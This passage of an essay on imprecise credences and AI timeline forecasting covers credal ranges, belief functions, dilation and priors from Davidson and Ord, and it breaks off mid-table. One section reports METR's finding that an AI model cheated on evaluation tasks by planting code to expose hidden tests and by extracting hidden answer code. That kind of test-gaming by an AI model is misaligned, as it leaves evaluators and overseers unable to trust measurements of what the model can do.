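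The principle of indifference gave conflicting answers when a forecaster divided up the dates differently, and it does the same for quantities that we can measure in two ways. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports an argument about this by the philosopher Jake Chandler. Suppose we know only that some measure of AI capability doubles every 4 to 12 months. If we treat all doubling times in that range as equally likely, there is a 50% chance that it doubles in under 8 months. But we could also say that the measure doubles one to three times a year. If we treat all those rates as equally likely, there is a 75% chance of the same event, which is now described as more than 1.5 doublings a year. A forecaster who uses the set of all probability functions doesn't have to choose between the two descriptions. However, the event's probability then ranges from 0 to 1, which creates a problem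 for learning.

### Which ranges express agnosticism

Bas van Fraassen argued in 1989 that every agnostic about God has a vague probability that ranges from 0 to some number x. Hájek (1998) disputed this in *Agnosticism meets bayesianism*. In *Do Vague Probabilities Really Scotch Pascal's Wager?*, Duncan (2003) judged Hájek's argument convincing. One difficulty is that if x is 0.05, the range is the same as Tom's in our example, and Tom is not agnostic.

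A range that includes 0 also restricts what a person can learn. In later work on Pascal's Wager, Hájek observed that updating on evidence never raises a probability of exactly 0. He called people with a range of [0, x] "skeptical agnostics", because they can never become believers. Duncan thinks "dogmatic" is a better word. He does not believe in God, but says that a booming voice from above and a proof of Goldbach's Conjecture written in the sky would change his mind.

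Suppose a new AI system produces a result that everyone considers 100 times as likely if p is true as if it is false. The ranges change as follows:

| Range before the result | Range after it |
|---|---|
| [0.05, 0.70] | [0.84, 0.996] |
| [0, 0.05] | [0, 0.84] |
| [0.001, 0.05] | [0.09, 0.84] |

Ines now believes p by any ordinary standard. Tom has gone from disbelief to a very wide range of probabilities, and further results of this kind would raise only its upper end. He should probably have said "between 0.1% and 5%", unless he thought that only success should convince him.

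Scott Sturgeon explains agnosticism by the width of the range. He calls any confidence that is not an exact number "thick". Friedman (2022) reviews his book *The Rational Mind* in *committed neutrality in the rational mind*. In the book, Sturgeon treats confidence as made up of attraction to a claim, repulsion from it and neutrality about it. For a range [l, u], the share of attraction is l, the share of repulsion is 1 − u, and the share of neutrality is the width, u − l. On Friedman's reading, a person suspends judgement when neutrality is the largest of the three.

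Ines has 0.05 of attraction, 0.30 of repulsion and 0.65 of neutrality, while Tom has no attraction, 0.95 of repulsion and 0.05 of neutrality. These values give the results we wanted, which are that Ines suspends judgement and Tom does not.

The theory works less well for narrow ranges in the middle. Since the three shares add up to 1, a person can suspend judgement only if her range is more than a third wide. Someone with a range of [0.4, 0.6] or an exact credence of 0.5 therefore doesn't believe, disbelieve or suspend judgement. Friedman objects that a person can surely suspend judgement on whether a fair coin will land heads. A religious agnostic might also become convinced that the chance of God's existence is exactly 50% without moving closer to belief or atheism. Sturgeon responds that being 50% sure of rain amounts to a definite yes in half of the possibilities and a definite no in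 the other half, with no reserve in either. Friedman replies that leaving both possibilities open is a good description of reserve.

Friedman seems right about the coin. Similarly, Deepak left open *whether* the AI system would complete its next task but had an exact view of *how likely* this was. Ines leaves open both whether p is true and how likely it is. A wide range is therefore a good way to report that she has no view on how likely p is, but a forecaster can be agnostic about p without a wide range.

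### Dempster–Shafer belief functions

Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed a theory in which a person can explicitly leave part of her belief uncommitted. For a yes-or-no question it works like this:

1. List the possible answers, here "yes" (p is true) and "no".
2. List the groups of answers that evidence might support: {yes}, {no} and {yes, no}.
3. Divide a total of 1, called mass, among these groups according to the strength of the evidence for each. Mass on {yes, no} is uncommitted, because it supports only the trivial claim that one of the answers is right.
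4. The *belief* in an answer is the mass on that answer alone.
5. The *plausibility* of an answer is the mass on every group that includes it. This equals 1 minus the belief in the other answer.

"Belief" here means a number from 0 to 1. When a question has more than two possible answers, the belief in a group of answers is the total mass assigned to that group and to every smaller group inside it.

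| Masses: yes / no / uncommitted | Belief in "yes" | Plausibility of "yes" | Belief in "no" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 / 0 / 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 / 0.95 / 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.05 / 0.30 / 0.65 | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.30 |

The first row describes someone with no commitment at all, and the second describes a firm disbeliever. Both have a belief of 0 in "yes", so that number has the same ambiguity as "I don't think so". Plausibility resolves the ambiguity, because "yes" is entirely plausible to the first person and hardly plausible to the second. In the earlier notation, a belief of 0 in "yes" corresponds to ¬Bp, and a high belief in "no" corresponds to B¬p. The third row reproduces Ines's range.

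The first two people can differ in this way because their beliefs in "yes" and "no" need not add up to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines a probability function by its additivity, and belief functions satisfy a weaker condition.

The masses might come from testimony. Suppose an engineer tells you that p is false, and you think there is a 95% chance that she knows what she is talking about. You put 0.95 on "no". The other 0.05 stays uncommitted rather than going to "yes", because if she knows nothing about the subject, her statement is no evidence either way. With ordinary probabilities you would have to divide that 0.05 between "yes" and "no", which means deciding how likely p is if her opinion is worthless.

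Dempster's rule combines independent sources by multiplying their masses. Suppose you give one source a 60% chance of being reliable, and it supports "no". You give another a 50% chance, and it supports "yes". They cannot both be reliable, so we discard that combination, which has a mass of 0.3, and divide the others by the remaining 0.7:

- Only the first is reliable: 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, which becomes 0.43 on "no".
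- Only the second is reliable: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which becomes 0.29 on "yes".
- Neither is reliable: 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2, which becomes 0.29 uncommitted.

Your belief in "yes" is now 0.29 and its plausibility is 0.57. You would have reached the same figures if you had started with all your mass uncommitted and then added the two sources, so starting uncommitted does not prevent you from learning.

Dempster's rule can give badly wrong results when sources conflict. For example, one adviser might put 0.99 on a milestone arriving by the end of 2030 and 0.01 on its arriving between 2031 and 2040, while another puts 0.99 on "after 2040 or never" and 0.01 on 2031 to 2040. The rule then gives all the mass to 2031 to 2040, because it is the only answer both advisers allow, even though both thought it extremely unlikely. Forecasters disagree about AI nearly this sharply, so pooling their opinions this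 way would be unwise.

### Learning after seventy failures

We can learn from evidence with credal sets too, if we choose them carefully. Suppose an AI milestone could have arrived in any of the past 70 years, roughly the time since the 1956 Dartmouth workshop, but did not. How likely is it to arrive next year?

Carla, who knew nothing about an AI system's success rate, started with the distribution Beta(1, 1). The sum a + b shows how many observed results a starting opinion is worth, so hers was worth two. The imprecise beta model fixes this sum, which statisticians write as s, but leaves open how to split it between a and b. The credal set contains every Beta(a, b) in which a and b are positive and add up to s. After k successes in n trials, each of these distributions gives the next trial a chance of (k + a)/(n + s). Since a can be anything between 0 and s, the range runs from k/(n + s)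 to (k + s)/(n + s). With s = 2, it develops like this:

| Results so far | Range for next year | In per cent |
|---|---|---|
| None | [0, 2/2] | 0 to 100% |
| 1 failure | [0, 2/3] | 0 to 67% |
| 10 failures | [0, 2/12] | 0 to 17% |
| 70 failures | [0, 2/72] | 0 to 2.8% |
| 70 failures, then 1 success | [1/73, 3/73] | 1.4 to 4.1% |

A forecaster who begins with no view about whether the milestone will arrive next year therefore ends up disbelieving that it will. (The midpoint of her range after 70 failures is 1/72, the same probability that Laplace's rule of succession gives.) Her lower probability stays at 0 throughout the failures, but one success raises it. This is possible because every probability of success in her set is above 0, though some are arbitrarily close to it, and a success raises them all.

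The result depends on s. With s = 10, the upper end after 70 failures would be 10/80, or 12.5%. It also depends on treating every year as an equally good trial, which is hard to defend for AI because researchers in 1960 had a tiny fraction of today's computing power and money. With s = 2, a forecaster who counted only the last five years would get [0, 2/7] (up to 29%) and could reasonably remain agnostic.

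### Why a vacuous set never learns

The imprecise beta model learns because each prior in its set has the weight of only two results. A fully vacuous set, which contains every possible prior for p, cannot learn this way.

After seeing the earlier result, which is 100 times as likely if p is true, someone who started with a credence of x ends with 100x/(1 + 99x). A credence of 0.5 rises to 0.99, but 0.01 rises only to about 0.5, and 0.0001 only to about 0.01. Any final credence r can be reached from a starting credence of r/(100 − 99r). The vacuous set contains all these starting credences, so it still covers everything from 0 to 1 after updating, which philosophers call belief inertia. Stronger evidence would not narrow the range, because the set also contains starting credences low enough to offset it.

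Duncan describes a person with a range of [0, 1] as "rigidly uncertain" and doubts that anyone is. Ordinary agnostics certainly aren't. Ines, for example, would change her mind if AI systems took over most remote jobs in 2028, so [0, 1] misrepresents her even if she says "it could be anything".

The statistician Peter Walley was not troubled by this result. In a passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he calls the vacuous model a trivial one for a trivial state of uncertainty, and recommends starting close to vacuous. If Ines starts at [0.01, 0.99], the same evidence takes her to about [0.50, 0.9999]. The philosopher Susanna Rinard concludes that nobody should ever have a vacuous prior. Another proposal is to change the updating rule so that it removes members that made the evidence extremely improbable. Bradley argues in *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (2022) that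 inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise credences, whereas Vallinder thinks it is quite general in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*.

Walley's advice is sensible, but it makes the choice of end points important. If Ines starts with [0.001, 0.99] instead of [0.01, 0.99], her lower probability after the evidence is 9% instead of 50%. She turned to ranges because she couldn't justify an exact number, but her conclusion now depends on whether her range starts at 0.01 or 0.001, and she can't justify that choice either.

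### Ranges that widen

Evidence can also widen a range, which philosophers call dilation. The best-known example comes from Roger White. Here is a version of it about AI.

A company tested an AI system last week. You know almost nothing about the system, and your probability that it passed is the range [0.1, 0.9]. A friend who knows the result takes a fair coin and writes the true outcome ("passed" or "failed") on the heads side and the false one on the tails side. She covers the original markings so that only the words are visible, then tosses the coin. Before you look, your credence in heads is exactly 0.5.

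The coin lands with "passed" facing up. If the system did pass, that word is on the heads side, so the coin has landed heads. If the system failed, the coin has landed tails. Your probability for heads must now equal your probability that the system passed, so it has widened from 0.5 to [0.1, 0.9]. If you had seen "failed", it would equal your probability that the system failed, which is also [0.1, 0.9]. You could have known before looking that your probability for heads would widen this way.

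White thinks this discredits imprecise credences. Seeing the word on the coin appears to give you no evidence about whether it landed heads, and if you know what your opinion will be in a minute, it seems you should have that opinion already.

The first complaint is weaker than it looks. Seeing "passed" is irrelevant to heads only for someone who thinks the system was exactly 50% likely to have passed. For someone who thinks it was 90% likely, seeing "passed" is good evidence of heads. You haven't ruled out 90% or 10%, so you can't say whether the word is evidence for heads or for tails.

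As for the second complaint, the expected future credence does equal the present one under each member of your credal set. Under the member at 0.9, the credence will move to 0.9 or 0.1 with equal chances, which averages 0.5. The final range is the same whichever way the coin lands, but the credence given by that member is 0.9 in one case and 0.1 in the other. So dilation is consistent, though it is still odd to lose an exact opinion by looking at a coin. Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* examines whether a different updating rule or a restriction on credal sets could prevent it. Eva and Stern's *Comparative Opinion Loss* shows that similar losses of opinion arise in a much broader class of theories, so abandoning ranges might not be enough to avoid the problem.

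Dilation also means that the width of a range doesn't reliably measure how little someone knows. After looking at the coin, you have more evidence but a wider range. The same can happen in AI forecasting, where an impressive score may count for or against a system's ability depending on whether it had seen the answers in training. A forecaster who can't tell whether it had may reasonably widen her range after hearing the score.

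### Elga's two bets

People act on forecasts, and a range can leave it unclear how to act. Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, argues that a perfectly rational person never has imprecise credences. Suppose someone offers Ines two bets on p, one right after the other. She knows about both in advance, cares only about money and won't change her mind about p between them.

| | p is true | p is false | Expected gain at 0.05 | Expected gain at 0.70 |
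|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bet A | −$10 | +$15 | +$13.75 | −$2.50 |
| Bet B | +$15 | −$10 | −$8.75 | +$7.50 |
| Both | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 | +$5 |

Each bet looks good at one end of Ines's range and bad at the other, so it seems she may refuse Bet A and then Bet B. But if she refuses both, she passes up a certain $5. Nobody with an exact credence would refuse both, because Bet A is worth taking below 0.6, Bet B is worth taking above 0.4, and every number meets at least one of these conditions. Ines misses a sure gain, although people often describe the argument as showing that ranges lead to a sure loss. Tom avoids the problem because Bet A is attractive and Bet B unattractive across his whole range, [0, 0.05].

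Elga considers and rejects several rules that would stop Ines from refusing both bets. She could bet according to the midpoint of her range, 0.375, and so value a ticket that pays $100 if p is true at exactly $37.50. But if her evidence can justify an exact price, it is hard to see why it couldn't justify an exact credence. Alternatively, refusing Bet A could narrow her range so that Bet B becomes attractive, but then her opinion would change without new evidence, as if putting on a poncho made a person more confident of rain. Or she could plan to accept Bet B if she refuses Bet A. Elga objects that Bet B's possible payoffs are the same whether or not anyone offered her Bet A, so if she cares only about money, the earlier offer shouldn't matter. He rejects rules that assess whole sequences of choices for the same reason.

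Elga later found that he had misjudged another rule, which tells people to choose the option whose lowest expected gain is highest. His 2010 paper claimed that this rule often allows a person to refuse both bets, but *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp* (Elga 2012) corrects that claim and concedes that his argument does not refute the rule. Ines would reason backwards from Bet B. If she has accepted Bet A, then accepting Bet B as well guarantees $5, while refusing it leaves her with a lowest expected gain of −$2.50, so she will accept. If she has refused Bet A, accepting Bet B has a lowest expected gain of −$8.75, so she will refuse it and get nothing. She therefore accepts Bet A, then Bet B. The rule still has drawbacks, and Elga notes that it sometimes requires a person to pay to *avoid* relevant information.

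Other philosophers dispute different steps of the argument. *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?* (Bradley and Steele, 2014) argues that Elga's assumptions about rational choice are too strong and that people with imprecise credences can make reasonable sequences of decisions. *Fuzzy Credence as Vague Credence* (Roberts, 2013) argues that Ines can escape the argument if her credence is vague in the way "tall" is. *Subjective Probabilities Need Not Be Sharp* (Chandler) agrees that Elga has not established his case, and adds that exact credences have serious difficulties with agnosticism.

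Elga's concession seems to refute his original claim that no acceptable rule forbids refusing both bets, unless choosing by the lowest expected gain has drawbacks serious enough to make that rule unacceptable. A forecaster who reports a range keeps information that a single number would lose, but she needs a further rule before she can act on the range, and it is harder to grade after the question resolves.

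### Three time horizons for one AI system

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, faced a similar choice in June 2026 when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks (METR, 2026). It wanted to estimate the model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need.

The difficulty was that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated, at a higher detected rate than any other public model METR had tested with the same basic setup. For example, it planted code in intermediate submissions to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The estimate depended heavily on how METR counted these attempts:

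| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | none given |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement of the model's capabilities. Someone who wanted one number might average them. If we take the last figure as exactly 270 hours, the ordinary average is about 117 hours. Forecasters often average such quantities on a logarithmic scale because they vary by large factors, and that average is about 60 hours. If the last figure were 1,000 hours, the two averages would be about 361 and 93 hours.

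Both averages assume that the three treatments should have equal weight, and METR gave no reason to think so. They also require an exact value for "over 270 hours", which is well beyond what METR's tasks can reliably measure.

A more basic problem with averaging the three figures is that they measure different things. Counting cheating as failure measures how long a task the model can complete within the rules. This may understate its ability, since it might have solved some of the tasks without cheating if it had tried. Counting cheating as success measures how often it can obtain a passing result by any means. Discarding the cheating attempts is useful only if the remaining tasks are a fair sample, and METR found that doing so left no data for several of the most informative long tasks.

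A range from 11.3 to over 270 hours would avoid the arbitrary weights, but it would still mix these questions together. Better tests could reduce the part of its width that reflects ignorance, but not the part that comes from not having decided what counts as success. METR reports each figure with its counting rule, which is more useful than an average or a range. A reader who wants to know whether the model can be trusted with a week of unsupervised work can look at the 11.3-hour figure, though even that has a confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours.

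METR still wrote that it did not believe GPT-5.6 Sol would enable fully automated AI research and development. It had just explained that other benchmark scores and the long-term trend suggested the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art, so it was expressing disbelief about automated research, even though its wording is literally compatible with having no view. It remained undecided about the time horizon. The benchmark scores came from OpenAI, which also had to approve the post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

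## Timelines: uncertainty about when, and the chance of never

Ines and Tom answered a question with one deadline, the end of 2030. Many forecasters instead give a timeline distribution, which assigns a probability to every possible arrival date of a milestone and to the possibility that it never arrives. We can then work out their answer for any deadline. Let F(t) be the probability that the milestone arrives by time t. F(t) cannot fall as t increases, because anything that has arrived by 2030 has also arrived by 2035. If a forecaster is certain that the milestone will arrive eventually, her F(t) approaches 1. Otherwise it levels off below 1, and the difference is her never-mass.

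Suppose three forecasters each give some milestone a 10% chance of arriving within five years. Lena thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any time between 4 and 14 years from now. Wim thinks it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 50 years. Nora thinks there is an 80% chance it will never arrive, but that if it does, it is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next ten years.

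| Forecaster | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena (late date) | 10% | 60% | 100% | 100% |
| Wim (wide spread) | 10% | 20% | 100% | 100% |
| Nora (never-mass) | 10% | 20% | 20% | 20% |

Lena's 10% is low because she expects the milestone later, and Nora's is low because she doubts it will ever happen. Wim's is low only because he spreads his probability evenly over the next 50 years, and five years is a tenth of that period. He would bet against the milestone arriving in the next five years, and if disbelief is just a credence of 20% or less, he disbelieves that it will. But he would make the same bet about any other five years in that period. Unlike Lena, he has no particular reason to think that five years is too soon.

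Lena, Wim and Nora would give similar answers to a question about five years. Lena would differ from the other two on a question about ten years, and Wim and Nora would differ from each other on one about fifty years.

The probability that a milestone arrives by time t is F(t) = (1 − N) × G(t), where N is the probability that it never arrives and G(t) is the probability that it arrives by time t *if it arrives at all*. Nora's probability of arrival within five years is 0.2 × 0.5, or 10%. Her case shows why a median date can mislead. If the milestone arrives, her median is five years from now, but her full curve never rises above 20%, so it has no median.

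### Having no idea when

Suppose someone says, "It could be next year or a hundred years from now, and I have no idea which." The obvious way to turn this into a curve is to spread the probability evenly between 1 and 100 years from now. The chance of arrival within t years is then (t − 1)/99.

Someone who doesn't know when AI will arrive might not even know the order of magnitude of the wait. A log-uniform distribution from 1 to 100 years gives equal probability to equal *ratios* of time, so arrival between 1 and 10 years from now is as likely as between 10 and 100. The chance of arrival within t years is then ln t / ln 100.

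| Spread from 1 to 100 years | Within 5 years | Within 10 years | Within 50 years | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 4% | 9% | 49% | 50.5 years |
| Log-uniform | 35% | 50% | 85% | 10 years |

Someone who reported only the 4% would sound like a firm disbeliever in AI arriving soon, while someone who reported the 35% would sound undecided. Neither has any evidence about dates that the other lacks. (The principle of indifference failed in the same way when a forecaster listed the dates differently.)

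The chance of arrival within five years also depends on the limits of the range. If we extend the range to 1,000 years, that chance falls to 0.4% on the uniform spread and 23% on the log-uniform one. For the 100-year range, moving the earliest date from one year to about five weeks raises the log-uniform figure from 35% to 57% but hardly changes the uniform one. A forecaster who uses a log-uniform spread must choose an earliest date later than zero, because there are infinitely many tenfold steps between zero and any later time.

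If five years pass without the milestone, the chance that it arrives in the next five rises slightly, to about 5%, under the uniform spread, but falls from 35% to 23% under the log-uniform spread.

A forecaster who cannot choose between the two distributions could report both and say that her probability for the next five years is between 4% and 35%. The range better reflects having no idea about the timing than either distribution does, because each distribution gives an exact probability for every deadline.

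### Seventy years without success

Another way to choose a curve is to start from ignorance about how hard the milestone is and update on the years in which nobody reached it, as Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule of succession does. Suppose each year of research has the same unknown chance q of success, and the first 70 years have all failed.

1. Before any results, treat every value of q from 0 to 1 as equally likely.
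2. If the true chance is q, the probability of 70 failures in a row is (1 − q)⁷⁰. Weight each value of q by this amount, so that high values lose nearly all their weight.
3. The chance of success next year is the weighted average of q, which is ∫q(1 − q)⁷⁰dq divided by ∫(1 − q)⁷⁰dq, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.
4. The first integral is 1/(71 × 72) and the second is 1/71, so the answer is 1/72, or 1.4%.

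After n failures, the same steps give a 1/(n + 2) chance of success on the next try. To find the chance of failing in all of the next ten years, we multiply the yearly chances of failure, lowering the estimated chance of success after each one. The product 71/72 × 72/73 × … × 80/81 cancels to 71/81, so the chance of at least one success is 10/81, or about 12%.

The chance of success within the next m years is m/(m + 71), which reaches 50% after 71 years and 90% only after 639. It keeps climbing towards 1, so the rule assigns no probability to never, but the distribution is extremely wide. If we again count credences between 20% and 80% as suspended judgement, a forecaster who uses the rule disbelieves in arrival within ten years, suspends judgement for deadlines from 18 to 283 years away, and believes in arrival by any later deadline.

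### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule gives the first year of research a 50% chance of success. Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, argues that this is too optimistic for an ambitious research project. The project he considers is building artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as computer programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human and at no greater cost. He imagines a person who went into isolation in 1956, when AI research began, and has since heard only how much effort goes into the field and that nobody has built AGI. He then asks what this person should have believed in 2021.

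Laplace's rule gives AGI a 20% chance by 2036 when applied to the failures up to 2020. But it would also have given a 91% chance of AGI within the first ten years of research. That figure becomes 83% if each trial lasts two years instead of one, and 99% if each lasts a month. The length of a trial is an arbitrary choice, so it should not affect the forecast.

To fix this, Davidson chooses the first-trial probability using common sense and the history of other projects, so he calls the resulting priors "semi-informative". If that probability is 1/N, his main version uses a Beta(1, N − 1) prior over the yearly chance of success, the same type of distribution that represented Carla's opinion of an AI system. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is 1/(N + n). Laplace's rule is the case where N = 2.

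| First-trial probability | Even chance of success within | AGI by 2036, given none by 2020 | Next ten years, given 70 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace) | 1 year | 20% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 99 years | 8.9% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 299 years | 4.2% | 2.6% |
| 1/1000 | 999 years | 1.5% | 0.9% |

The third column holds Davidson's figures, and the last applies his formula to the 70 years used above. He favours values from 1/1000 to 1/100, with 1/300 as his central choice. He bases these values on comparisons with AGI. For example, he lists 11 major achievements of science and engineering that took a median of 75 years, and cites an estimate that a notable unsolved mathematical conjecture has about a 1/170 chance of being resolved in any given year. He calls all these arguments fairly weak.

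A common reason for scepticism is that people have been trying to build AGI for seventy years without success. The table shows that how much this should lower a forecast depends on the starting probability. Seventy failures take Laplace's forecaster from 1/2 to 1/72, but they take someone who started at 1/300 only to 1/370. Her forecast is low mainly because she expected the project to be long. Davidson concludes that failure so far cannot by itself justify a probability much below 5% for AGI by 2036. Anyone who goes lower must have some other reason, such as thinking from the outset that AGI would take hundreds or thousands of years, which is a substantial opinion that the failures do not support.

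The start date matters less than one might expect. Counting failures only from 2000, roughly when computing power comparable to the brain's became affordable, raises the 2036 figure from 8.9% to 12% if the first-trial probability is 1/100, and from 4.2% to 4.8% if it is 1/300. One could also count from 5000 BC, arguing that people have been trying to automate their work since then. Davidson gives ancient years less weight because they saw very little technological progress, and a first-trial probability of 1/300 then yields about 3%. Weighting every year equally would reduce the figure to about 0.2%.

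The choice of what counts as a trial matters more. A trial could be a calendar year, a 1% increase in the total researcher-years spent on AI, or a 1% increase in the computing power used for the largest AI system so far. Researcher-years and computing power were both growing fast, so using either would put many more trials between 2020 and 2036. Davidson's central estimate rises from 4% with calendar years to 8% with researcher-years and 15% with computing power.

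He also puts some initial weight on AGI being impossible. Each failure raises this weight, since failure is certain if AGI is impossible, and the increase is larger if the rest of the forecast was more optimistic. Starting from 20%, the weight on impossibility reaches 23% by 2020 if the first-trial probability was 1/300, and 67% if it was 1/10. With Laplace's 1/2, it would reach 94%. This is a good reason not to start from 1/2, because a forecaster who initially thought AGI would probably be easy would by now be almost certain that it is impossible.

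Davidson combines these options into a central estimate of 8% for AGI by 2036 (range 1% to 18%) and 20% by 2100 (range 5% to 35%). Most of the remaining 80% is the chance that AGI arrives after 2100, as we would expect from such a wide spread, rather than the chance that it never arrives. Davidson gave impossibility an initial weight of 10%, and the failures up to 2020 could not have raised that above 30%.

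A commenter on *Grokking "Semi-informative priors over AI timelines"*, a visual guide to the framework, objects that there was no clear "first trial" and that it makes no sense to give one a probability. Davidson has a reasonable answer to part of this. His formulas describe a family of curves over the total effort that AGI requires, and we can use those curves without believing that research consists of separate trials. A first-trial probability of 1/300 means an even chance of AGI within the first 299 years. Someone still has to choose the first-trial probability, and that choice affects the result more than any other input.

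The isolated person also knows nothing about what AI systems can do. Davidson leaves out this evidence on purpose and offers his result as a starting point for people who have it. He does work out one small update. If AGI has not arrived by 2025, his central estimate for 2036 falls from 8% to 4.6%. Anyone forecasting in 2026 also knows how far AI has come since 2021, and for most people that evidence will matter far more than the prior.

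### Ord's broad timelines

Forecasters who use that evidence still produce wide curves. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord gives his own curve for transformative AI, meaning roughly AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from 3 to 100 years from now. He gives about a 1 in 5 chance that it arrives in the next five years, between the 4% of the uniform spread and the 35% of the log-uniform one. Only 10% of his probability lies beyond 100 years, so the chance he gives to it never arriving can be at most 10%.

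Ord compares his curve with that of Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the authors of the scenario *AI 2027* and a well-known proponent of short timelines. Kokotajlo's milestone is an AI system at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. As Ord describes the curve, its peak is in 2028, but Kokotajlo gives only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The median is 2030, and the 80% interval runs from 2027 to some time after 2050. Divided by American presidential terms, the probabilities are 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. (Kokotajlo's group has since reported, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), that its timelines have become slightly shorter.)

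Ord imagines Kokotajlo explaining his forecast curve to a policymaker, who replies that he evidently has "no idea when it will happen". Ord thinks this reply understates what the curve conveys but is a much better summary than "4 years", which most people would take to mean "between 3 and 5 years".

He is right about "4 years", but "no idea" leaves out much of what Kokotajlo believes. Kokotajlo gives a 63% chance that AI of this kind arrives by the end of the next presidential term, and only a little over 10% that it arrives more than 25 years from now. He would bet heavily against anyone who thought it was at least 25 years off. He has no view about the exact year, since he gives no single year much more than a 25% chance, but someone can be agnostic about every particular year and still have firm beliefs about the decade.

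People who agree on a wide curve can also sound as if they disagree. One person says that AI could transform the world within a few years, and another says that it is more likely to take 10 to 20 years than just a few. Ord points out that both statements are true on his own curve. He suspects that much of the dispute over timelines comes from people describing different parts of similar distributions.

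### Whether disagreement justifies a wide curve

Ord thinks nearly everyone should have a broad curve, for two reasons. First, well-informed people disagree so much that having a narrow curve means giving very little chance to your peers seeing things more clearly than you do, "when that actually happens half the time". Second, many of these people have broad curves themselves. He suggests that averaging the curves of three forecasters, Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and Ege Erdil, would be a reasonable approach. In 2023, the three had very different medians for when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs.

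Suppose one expert spreads her probability evenly over 2 to 6 years from now, and another spreads his over 20 to 40 years. The first gives a 75% chance of arrival within five years and the second gives none. If you trust them equally and average their forecasts, your chance of arrival within five years is 37.5%. Their disagreement also widens your curve, which stretches from 2 years to 40 even though each of theirs is fairly narrow.

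But the result depends on the weights. Your chance for the next five years is 67.5% if you trust the first expert nine times as much as the second, and 7.5% if you trust the second nine times as much as the first. Ord's "half the time" holds for two people who are equally likely to be right. A forecaster with good evidence that her method is more reliable than her critics' doesn't have to treat them as equals. Few people have such evidence about AI timelines, and Ord presents his conclusion as advice for most people, so this exception limits his argument without refuting it.

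The experts may also be forecasting different things. Ord contrasts Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, with Erdil. In early 2025, Amodei expected a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030, while Erdil's median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. Some of that gap reflects disagreement about how fast AI will improve, but some of it may come from the difference between having brilliant AI systems and having automated every remote job. Averaging the two forecasts would repeat the mistake of averaging METR's three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, which measured different things. Ord warns about differences in definitions, and his own example of three forecasters avoids the problem because they answered the same question.

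Averaging forecasts can also count the same disagreement twice. If a forecaster has already widened her curve because others disagree with her, averaging it with theirs gives their views extra weight. Ideally we would average the curves that experts would have had before hearing from each other, but they rarely publish those.

Experts can all be wrong together, and an average of their curves doesn't account for this. Ord reproduces a graph in which the average time until AGI on the forecasting platform Metaculus fell from about 50 years to about 5 years within five years. Somebody who had averaged those forecasters' opinions at the start would have had to make the same revision. This is a reason to use a wider curve than the average, and I think it is a better reason than the experts' disagreement.

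Ord has a good case against narrow curves, but his argument doesn't establish where to centre a broad one. His curve and Kokotajlo's are both broad, yet Ord gives about a 20% chance of arrival in the next five years, while Kokotajlo gives 50% by 2030, though for a somewhat different milestone. Ord's argument also doesn't settle the probability that AGI never arrives, which depends on whom we count as an expert. If four of five experts are certain that AGI will arrive and the fifth gives it a 50% chance, the average probability that it never arrives is 10%, but excluding the fifth expert reduces it to zero.

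### An 80% chance before 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey of its large Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), conducted between 20 April and 11 May 2026. Panelists gave the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. They then gave the year they expected this to happen, assuming that it would.

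The definition of AGI was demanding. It required a commercially available system that could outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the job's useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of agreement before 2100. If agreement does come by then, the median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, also gave 80%, with a median of 2047. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8 gives the experts' overall curve. This is the formula F(t) = (1 − N) × G(t), except that N here is the probability of no agreement before 2100.

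| Deadline | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

The Forecasting Research Institute's heading for this result gives 2050 as the median forecast but omits the condition. The figures imply about a 40% chance by 2050, though many readers will take the heading to mean 50%. If we draw a straight line between the 2050 and 2065 figures, the overall probability reaches 50% around 2057.

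With the same 20% and 80% thresholds as before, a person with this curve is a disbeliever for any deadline up to 2039, agnostic for deadlines between then and the end of the century, and a believer for 2100. Calling this person a sceptic or a believer about AGI without giving a date would be misleading.

Even the 40% is only approximate. The 80% and the 2050 are each medians across the panel, and may come from different people. Take three experts:

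| Expert | Chance before 2100 | Chance by 2050, if so | Overall chance by 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 95% | 20% | 19% |
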